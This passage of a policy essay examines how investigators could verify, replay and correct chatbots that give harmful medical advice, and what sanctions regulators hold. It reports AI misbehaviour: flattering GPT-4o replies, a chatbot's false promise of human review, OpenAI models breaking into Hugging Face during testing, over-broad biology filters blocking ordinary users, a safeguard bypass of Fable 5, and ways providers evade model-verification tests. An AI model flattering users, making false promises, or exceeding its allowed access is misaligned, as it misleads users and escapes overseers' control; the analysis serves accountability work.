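In principle, a company could instead supply a mathematical proof that a certain model produced a reply, without revealing the weights. Such proofs are still too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a small model, Llama 2 7B, so proving a 200-token reply would take about six days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, in which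 the company commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals a few randomly chosen parts. For now, signed records are cheap enough for every chatbot, and a regulator could reasonably require the sealed chips for systems that prescribe drugs.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

Without attestation, outsiders can only compare behaviour. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem of testing whether replies from a trusted copy and replies from the suspect service could have come from the same source. Later tests look for replies that differ sharply between models.

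Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. A tiny change to the weights will usually make one word more likely, so a service that used to alternate between the words starts giving only one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to pick from a list of letters, numbers or colours. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and the options they pick most often differ from model to model.

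Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, identify models by asking about facts so obscure that a model can only just recall them. A model often repeats the same wrong answer to such a question, and other models are less likely to give that answer. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a subtler fraud, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It scores each reply by how unlikely the advertised model would be to produce it, adjusts for differences that affect all the replies, and counts those that still seem unlikely.

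| Test | Result | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Can detect a single step of extra training | Only 23% of the services it checked on one large marketplace revealed the probabilities it needs |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 8 lasting changes in 53 services over 23 days | Can't identify what changed |
| Miao and colleagues | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four advertised models, with 250 requests per test | Harmless changes of settings can trigger it |
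| Fang and colleagues | Caught all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 honest cases | Needs a trusted copy of the service |
| *API-TAIL* | Usually catches a provider that swaps 10% of replies, with false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests of any honest service | Needs the advertised model's weights |

The most sensitive tests can raise an alarm even when the model is the same. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but made large changes to its instructions or settings, their test raised an alarm every time for GPT-6 Sol. They set the test's false alarm rate at about 5%, so a watchdog checking 100 honest services would expect about five alarms even if nobody had changed anything. An alarm is therefore a good reason to ask a company questions, but it is poor evidence of fraud.

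Tests that tolerate harmless changes can miss real ones. Fang and colleagues' test did well, with no false alarms in 30 trials under varied settings, but most of the substitutes were quite different models. *API-TAIL* was much less reliable at detecting the previous release of the same model. In one set of tests, with 10% of replies swapped, it detected that release 69% of the time when one company hosted it and never when the developer did. Investigators often need to tell such releases apart to learn whether a harmful reply came from the version before or after an update.

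A provider intent on cheating can also evade the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses providers that swap models at random or use the genuine model only when they suspect a test. A provider that recognises the test questions can send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

All of these tests need a running service, so they can't identify a model that has already been retired. But an outside laboratory could prepare by collecting answers from popular models while they are available. Miao and colleagues use a reference set of 5,000 answers, which cost between 6 and 96 cents for each of the four models they priced. If OpenAI later gave an investigator a copy of a retired version, the investigator could ask it the same questions under the same instructions and compare the answers. A mismatch would show that something was different, though a match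 wouldn't prove that the copy was genuine.

### Duties to keep old versions

None of this helps if the developer has deleted the weights. The Cicero Institute's first bill would require a licensed company to keep an "immutable" snapshot of every version it deployed, including the weights, the decision logic and the written instructions. The company would keep each snapshot for two years so that the board could replay what the software had done with a particular patient. Once the company received formal notice of an investigation, it couldn't alter or delete any snapshot related to the period under investigation.

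This is a good rule with several gaps. The bill doesn't say when the two years begin. Suppose a company deploys a version in January 2025 and a patient who followed its advice dies in February 2026. In California the family generally has until February 2028 to sue for wrongful death. If the two years start at deployment, the company could delete the snapshot in January 2027. The two years should start when the company stops using the version.

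The freeze should also cover the versions immediately before and after the one under investigation, because comparing them could show which update introduced the fault. The duty falls on the company that provides the medical service, but that company may be renting its model from a developer. A clinic whose chatbot runs on an OpenAI model doesn't have the weights, so it can't keep them. The law would have to require the developer to keep the weights and the clinic to keep its own instructions and documents.

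In November 2025, Anthropic voluntarily committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. That is much longer than two years, but the commitment doesn't cover the instructions, filters and server software used with those weights. It also gives investigators no right to use the models, and it might not hold if the company went bankrupt. OpenAI publishes the dates on which it will withdraw models, but investigators can't tell from those dates whether it will keep the weights.

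The lawsuit in Wan's case should protect the evidence. Other families had sued over GPT-4o before she died, so OpenAI may already have been obliged to keep some versions of the model. But a public investigator shouldn't have to depend on someone else's lawsuit, particularly when a death leads to a complaint but no claim for damages.

### What storage would cost

Leading developers don't usually publish the size of their models, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The figures in the table are based on two bytes per weight and a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month, which is roughly the price of ordinary cloud storage. In the ordinary case, the developer releases a completely new set of weights every two weeks. In the extreme case, the model is ten times larger and changes every day.

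| | Ordinary case | Extreme case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of weights | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Storage for one version | 2 terabytes | 20 terabytes |
| Versions per year | 26 | 365 |
| Storage for a year of versions | 52 terabytes | 7,300 terabytes |
| Cost of keeping each version for two years | About $25,000 | About $3.5 million |

A second copy in another location would double the cost. Storing the instructions, filters and settings would add very little to it, but a large document store could add a lot. Many updates change only the instructions or a small part of the model, so a company could store one full copy and the differences. A company that can train a model of that size could afford even the extreme case.

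Running an old version costs more than storing it. The trillion-weight model would need about 16 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. At $3 per chip per hour, that is $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year if it ran continuously, but an investigator would need it for only a few days. The company would also have to keep the original software and suitable chips to run the weights for replays. Cost is still a weak argument against keeping versions, although a small company that deploys its own model might need help with the machines.

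### Objections to giving investigators access

Developers have good reason to worry about secrecy, because a competitor could learn a great deal from a model's weights, training data and hidden instructions. But investigators can use secrets without publishing them. For example, they could report that training had rewarded the model for agreeing with users, and leave out the training data itself. The law could also make leaking the material a crime, as English law does for protected testimony held by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB).

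Secrecy also makes it harder for the family and the company to challenge the findings. A medical tribunal lets the doctor's lawyers question the expert. An AI investigator could let experts for both sides repeat the important tests under the same confidentiality rules.

Theft is a more serious danger. Somebody who steals the weights of a powerful model can run it without filters and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, whereas stealing a doctor's notes exposes only one patient's secrets. A public archive of every company's weights would be a very attractive target. Investigators rarely need to take the weights away, so there is no need to build one.

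Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers let investigators work on their premises, or give them a special connection to the model with technical support. They would reserve the deepest access for incidents serious enough to justify it. For most replays, investigators need only send the recorded context to the old version and read the replies. Importance sampling requires the weights, and tracing a behaviour to its origin requires the training data as well, but investigators could run both analyses on the developer's machines. Starting with the least access that can answer the question would reduce the number of people who see secret information.

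If investigators work on the developer's premises, the developer could load the wrong version of the model, or watch what they test and prepare its defence. Comparing the weights with a hash deposited at release would expose a wrong version. To stop the developer from watching, the investigators could run their own test software inside the sealed part of a chip. *Attestable Audits* describes a way to do this for safety tests while keeping the model encrypted whenever it is outside the sealed area.

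The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and Ezell and colleagues offer this as a template for investigations. These government institutes have technical staff and experience of handling unreleased models. However, they tested o1 with OpenAI's cooperation, and an investigator needs access even when the company would rather refuse. The institutes would be useful as laboratories, with the investigator supplying the legal power to demand the model.

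An independent body could also hold a second copy of each version in encrypted escrow, with the key split as it would be for chat records, in case the company goes bankrupt or loses its copy. Thieves could target the second copy too, so escrow makes most sense for models that could do little damage if stolen. For the most powerful models, it would be safer to keep both copies in the developer's secure facilities and deposit only the hashes outside, even though the developer could then destroy the evidence. A heavy penalty for missing copies would discourage that.

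An investigation could also reveal new ways to misuse a model. Suppose investigators find that a certain story reliably gets an old version to give lethal advice. The same story may work on its successor, so publishing the transcript could help people who want that advice. Software security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and investigators could do the same. The delay needs a fixed limit, or a company could keep an embarrassing report secret by never finishing the fix.

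Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, because investigators can download the original without the developer's permission and its weights are already public. But someone else may have modified the version that caused the harm. If a small company fine-tunes an open model on its own medical advice and sells the result as a chatbot, the original developer may never have seen the version that hurt a patient. The company that made the changes should have to keep the snapshot. It could store only its changes and a hash of the original, as long as a copy of the original remains available.

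Nobody can enforce this duty on a person who downloads a model, alters it and runs it at home. If the output harms that person, the only copy of the version involved may be on their computer, and the investigator would have to ask the family for it.

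## Corrective recommendations and sanctions against developers

Suppose an investigator has replayed a conversation in which a chatbot told a woman with epilepsy to stop taking lamotrigine immediately. The investigator knows how often that version of the model gives this advice and which part of the context makes it more likely. The developer now has to fix the fault, and someone has to check that the fix works.

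### What a usable recommendation contains

A recommendation to "improve the safety of medical advice" would be almost worthless, because a developer could accept it and change very little. A coroner's prevention report leaves the choice of remedy to the recipient, who can then send back a vague reply. An investigator of AI outputs could be much more exact, as in this invented example:

| Part | Example |
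| --- | --- |
| Failure | The March version told a user with epilepsy to stop lamotrigine at once |
| Evidence | 240 of 1,000 replays gave dangerous advice, but only 60 did so without a stored note that the user disliked doctors |
| Change | Stop stored notes from influencing advice about prescription drugs, or make another change that passes the same test |
| Test of success | No dangerous reply among 30,000 replies to new test conversations, and almost no rise in refusals of harmless questions about medicines |
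| Date | A temporary filter within 7 days, a lasting fix within 60, and a repeat of the test after six months |

The developer knows its own system best, so it should be free to choose a different fix from the one recommended, but the investigator should choose how to test it. If the developer sees the test conversations in advance, it can train the model to answer those correctly and leave the fault in place for everyone who words the question differently. The investigator should give the developer some examples to work with and keep the rest secret. Once the fix is in place, the investigator should use ordinary accounts to try the secret examples on the public service.

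A test of 30,000 replies will usually catch a version that gives one dangerous reply in 10,000. But if a single dangerous reply counts as a failure, a version ten times safer would still fail about 26% of the time (1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰). An investigator that imposed penalties without retesting would therefore penalise some developers that had fixed the problem. It could instead run a larger test after a narrow failure. In 300,000 replies, the safer version would give about three dangerous replies and the other about thirty, which is an easy difference to detect.

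Without the limit on refusals, a chatbot could pass the safety test by refusing every question about medicines, and those refusals can hurt people too.

### Remedies and their side effects

| Remedy | Main attraction | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the hidden instructions | Takes hours | The model may not follow them in a long conversation, and they can distort unrelated answers |
| Add a filter | Takes days and leaves the model alone | Blocks harmless questions, and users can reword harmful ones |
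| Retrain the model | Can change the behaviour everywhere | Takes longer and can introduce new faults |
| Withdraw the version | Certain to stop that version's replies | Users lose something they rely on, and the replacement may share the fault |
| Warn users | Cheap, and can reach people who have already had bad advice | Many people ignore warnings |

Filters can keep ordinary users from getting help. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it feared that someone might use the model to develop a biological weapon, so it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this also affected people who wanted help with symptoms or lab results. In August, the company introduced a narrower filter, which diverted about 85% fewer questions in its tests. An investigator that asks for a filter in a hurry should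 expect a similar problem and set a date for narrowing the filter.

A chatbot company can search its logs for people who received the same bad advice and write to them directly, telling them to speak to a doctor before changing their dose. Drug companies usually can't do this, and a general notice that chatbots make mistakes probably does little. The search would mean running software over private conversations, and the message could reveal an illness to someone who shares the account. These intrusions on privacy seem justified when the advice could kill.

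### How OpenAI has corrected its own models

A developer can act quickly without an outside investigator, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The company released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April, changed the model's hidden instructions two days later to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI then published a fairly candid review. Automated tests and a small trial with users had looked good, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway. It suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the problem. It promised to test for flattery and to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

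Anyone with a ChatGPT account could check that the worst flattery had stopped, but outsiders had neither the training data nor the withdrawn version they needed to check OpenAI's explanation. They also couldn't find out how many people had acted on bad advice during those few days. The earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored wasn't necessarily free of the tendency to flatter. Nine months later, according to Bowen Wan's parents, GPT-4o was praising their daughter for avoiding a blood test.

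OpenAI's later changes for users in distress are harder to assess. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025. The next month it reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations, but gives no results from them. It also describes a planned feature that would notify a person the user trusts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company added a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026.

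Parents can confirm that the controls exist, and researchers can try the current models. But OpenAI wrote the test behind the 91% figure, defined what counted as a desired response and used its own software to grade the replies. The improvement may well be real, and an outside investigator could check by running its own conversations through both versions. This would take days if OpenAI had kept the old one.

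Lawsuits don't automatically let the public check the evidence. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that the family had quoted their son's chats selectively, and it filed the transcripts under seal, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

### A ladder of sanctions

If a developer ignores a recommendation, someone needs the power to enforce it. Governments already have most of the necessary powers, but these are scattered across laws written for other purposes.

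| Step | Existing power | Has anyone used it against an AI developer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public finding | CAISI, a US government centre, evaluates models | Yes, but officials have reportedly told it to stop publishing |
| Required reply | Information requests under the EU's AI Act; subpoenas by US states | Yes, both in 2026 |
| Monitored conditions | Binding commitments under the AI Act; yearly independent audits under Illinois's SB 315 | Not yet; the Illinois audits start in 2028 |
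| Restricted use | AI Act | No, though the US government has asked OpenAI to limit a release |
| Suspension | European data protection law | Yes, in Italy in 2023 |
| Fine | AI Act; data protection law; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Yes, under data protection law in Italy |
| Withdrawal | AI Act; US export controls | Yes, under US export controls in June 2026 |

A regulator doesn't have to impose sanctions in order of severity. A slow reply to a minor finding might justify another letter, while a developer that kept running a system with a lethal fault after a warning could face suspension immediately.

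#### Findings and replies

Publishing findings requires few resources from a regulator and can embarrass a company into acting. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is well placed to do this because it has tested models from the leading American developers. But in June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

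The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the requests were more complex than the label "simple" in their title suggested. The office had good reason to ask, because OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

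New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively". It was preparing to go public, so it had an unusually strong reason to avoid looking evasive.

#### Conditions and restrictions

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can negotiate with a developer and make the developer's promises legally binding. These promises resemble the undertakings that the GMC agrees with doctors. Illinois's audits could help check such promises, but they will cover a developer's safety practices as a whole, so an auditor might never look at a particular dangerous answer about a drug.

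The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. In September 2026, responding to incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could do this "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the incidents as the first test of the new powers. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will have to choose its cases carefully. A model that gives bad medical advice would probably have to do so on a large scale to get the same priority as one that hacks other companies.

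The American government has also restricted a model's use without a formal order. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to DW, and OpenAI did so. A request like this is quick, but the developer can't appeal it and the public can't see what evidence prompted it.

#### Suspension and fines in Italy

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing a data leak and the lack of both an age check and a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. About two weeks later, the authority published conditions and a deadline. OpenAI met enough of the conditions to restore the service on 28 April. It had added clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

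Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period and challenged it in court. Data protection law is poorly suited to dealing with harmful advice, though, because it covers how a company handles personal data. A chatbot can comply fully and still tell someone to stop taking an epilepsy drug.

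#### The suits by US states

Kentucky's lawsuit against Character Technologies in 2026 was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and designed the chatbot to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then gave them dangerous medical advice, among other harms.

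The eight states are seeking several levels of correction and sanction at once. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists civil penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT. Some of the states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it already had strong protections for children and wanted policies that applied to the whole industry.

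These suits are the closest any American authority has come to bringing a disciplinary case against OpenAI over bad advice. They rest on consumer protection law, so the states have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was deceptive or unfair. A developer that disclosed a high harm rate might have a better defence than one that never measured its harm rate but advertised its product as safe.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

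Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners working on computer security. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

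Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter anyway, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the filter. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

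This shows that a government can make a developer withdraw a model. After a single government letter, Anthropic withdrew a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Within three weeks, the company had built a specific fix and a government laboratory had tested it. No investigation described in a coroner's report or a medical tribunal's decision has led to a correction nearly as quickly.

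The procedure was much worse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company was defending its own product, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't share. But outsiders can't judge, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

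The legal basis is also doubtful. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the likely statute as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department often uses such letters for sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) raises the question of whether export law covers people who merely use a model.

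At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making policy through private letters to individual companies.

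An emergency procedure could be both fast and fair. The regulator would suspend the model, then send the developer written reasons and the main evidence within a day or two, and put its case to an independent judge within two weeks. It would state exactly what the developer must fix, and test rival models for the same fault. It could withhold details that would help an attacker if the judge saw them. Italy's regulator did some of this in 2023, when it published its order and the conditions for lifting it.

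The United States has not yet adopted such a procedure. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers share new models with the government before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers can hardly be expected to follow rules they haven't seen, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which models the framework covers.

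### How large the fines are

News reports put OpenAI's revenue for 2025 at about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. At that rate, the company would earn back the maximum fines quickly:

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 2 hours |
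| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover, about $390 million | 11 days |
| EU data protection law | 4% of worldwide turnover, about $520 million | 15 days |

The AI Act caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage cap rises as a company grows, whereas the American caps matter less every year. The American laws also mostly punish a company for failing to publish a safety framework, follow it or report an incident. A developer that meets all three requirements can release a model that gives terrible medical advice without owing anything under either law.

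State consumer laws can cost developers much more because penalties add up across violations. Florida allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted every misled user as a separate violation, 100,000 users would bring the maximum to $1 billion. Courts have wide discretion in counting violations, so a developer can't easily predict the total. The same kind of suit has already won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI*, although Meta takes in that much in less than two days.

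How well a fine deters a company depends on the company's chance of getting caught. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by delaying a fix, and a regulator catches one such delay in ten. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make the delay unprofitable on average. Better logs and reporting duties would raise the chance of detection, so smaller fines would deter just as well. Losing a product for a month may hurt a rich developer far more than any fine in the table.

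### Suspending a model that a billion people use

Suspending a whole chatbot service mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong and are in no danger. If a billion people use the chatbot and one in a thousand will ask it about stopping a prescription drug, a suspension to protect that million would also take the service away from 999 million others.

Suspending a chatbot would harm some of its users. Without it, a man worried about chest pain at night might not be told to call an ambulance. Blind people use chatbots to describe images, and small businesses build products on them. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023. They found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and that more people started using tools to get around the block. A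 suspension may therefore do the most harm in its first few days and protect people less as users find ways around it.

People also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. An abrupt withdrawal could be dangerous for someone in a crisis who talks to the model every night, even if the model has been bad for them.

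Suspending one function is usually better than suspending the whole model. Anthropic's biology filter in effect did this, since a weaker model answered users' biology questions while Fable 5 remained available for everything else. A regulator could order a developer to stop its chatbot from producing schedules for coming off epilepsy drugs, while still allowing it to explain that abrupt withdrawal is dangerous and to say when to call for help. The developer would also have to apply the restriction to other companies' products built on the model.

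A filter works only if the fault is confined to requests it can recognise. It can recognise a question about lamotrigine, but a tendency to agree with the user is much harder to filter out because it might affect advice about medicines, money and marriage in the same conversation. In that case, the regulator should ask whether the developer has an earlier version without the fault. Returning to that version, as OpenAI did in April 2025, removes the dangerous behaviour while letting people keep using a chatbot. Suspending the whole model makes sense when no safe version exists and the harm is serious enough to outweigh the model's benefits.

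### Appeals

A developer should be able to challenge both the finding and the remedy. It might accept that its model gave dangerous advice but argue that the regulator's test was unrepresentative, or that adding a filter would work as well as withdrawing the model. The people harmed should also have a right to challenge a lenient decision, since a regulator that depends on a developer's cooperation may be reluctant to upset it.

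The AI Act gives developers reasonable protection against fines. The Commission has to send its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. By contrast, the American export control statute exempts most decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review government agencies, so Anthropic would have had to challenge a decision on narrower grounds, such as a violation of the Constitution.

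One possible ground is freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. That would be sensible, because a government with the power to withdraw models that give dangerous advice could also use it to suppress models that criticise the government.

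A dangerous model shouldn't stay in use throughout a two-year appeal. But if every order takes effect immediately, a developer could win its appeal after its customers have left. The court could hear urgent cases within weeks. The regulator could limit immediate orders to faults that risk death or serious injury, and wait to collect fines until the appeal is decided.

### Developers abroad

A regulator has the most power over a developer that earns money in its territory. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and it requires most of them to appoint a representative there. OpenAI and Anthropic have too many European customers to ignore the Act.

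A developer with little local business can be harder to sanction. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a popular chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data. The companies had told the authority that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. When a foreign developer won't cooperate, a regulator with the right powers could order app stores to remove the app, and local hospitals and businesses to stop using the model.

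### Open weights

DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy could still download the model or use it through another company. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards. A developer ordered to fix a fault can publish a corrected version, but every old copy keeps working.

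Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can work at the right chokepoints. For harmful advice, the most useful chokepoint is probably the company that runs the model for the public. Few patients download a model and run it at home, so a regulator could reach most of them by ordering these companies to switch to the corrected version or add a filter. It could also ask download sites to put a warning on the old version.

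A Tech Policy Press essay opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. This argument is stronger before release than after it, because a developer can't recall a faulty model once the weights are published. The developer therefore has more reason to measure harm rates in advance, and a regulator could fairly fine one that published weights without doing so.

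### The case for leaving it to the courts

Some people would rely on lawsuits instead of a regulator, and they have good arguments. A successful suit pays the injured family, whereas a fine goes to the government. Families' lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and they have a strong incentive to find what a company would rather hide. Damages can grow with the harm, so a legislature doesn't have to guess the right maximum penalty. A president who could dismiss a review board's members couldn't end a lawsuit in a California court. Companies also respond before anyone wins, and Bloomberg Government reports that some chatbot companies have begun changing their practices to prepare for investigations.

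But a court can only decide the cases that people bring. The pharmacist who catches a chatbot's methotrexate mistake has no injury to sue over, and nobody will hire a lawyer over a missed $20 refund. Even a death may not lead to a judgment on the chatbot's advice. Wan's parents have to prove that the advice contributed to her death, which is medically uncertain. An investigator could establish that the model regularly gave dangerous advice, and get the model fixed, without determining whether the advice contributed to her death.

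Lawsuits are also slow to correct a fault that may need only a small change. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes the suit over Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in August 2025. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT told him that describing an imminent plan would bring in a human reviewer and the police. He described one on the day he died, and nobody came. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could, within days, have stopped the chatbot from making that false promise. The lawsuit joined a group of similar cases in February 2026, and the families may wait years for a verdict. OpenAI itself describes court processes as "lengthy and, at times, opaque".

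If the parties settle, the company may pay without explaining what went wrong or showing that it has fixed the problem. A judge can order changes, as the families and the states have asked, but would need someone to design the tests and repeat them after each update. The threat of damages can discourage safety work, because a company that measures its model's harm rate creates evidence that could be used against it in court. If the law required the tests, companies could not legally skip them to avoid creating that evidence.

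An investigator could make lawsuits against developers work better. If the law let families use the investigator's replays and test results in court, as American families can use the NTSB's factual reports, they wouldn't need to pay experts to reconstruct a model that only the developer has. The law could also keep the investigator's opinion about the cause out of the trial, so that engineers would have less reason to treat an interview as the start of a lawsuit.
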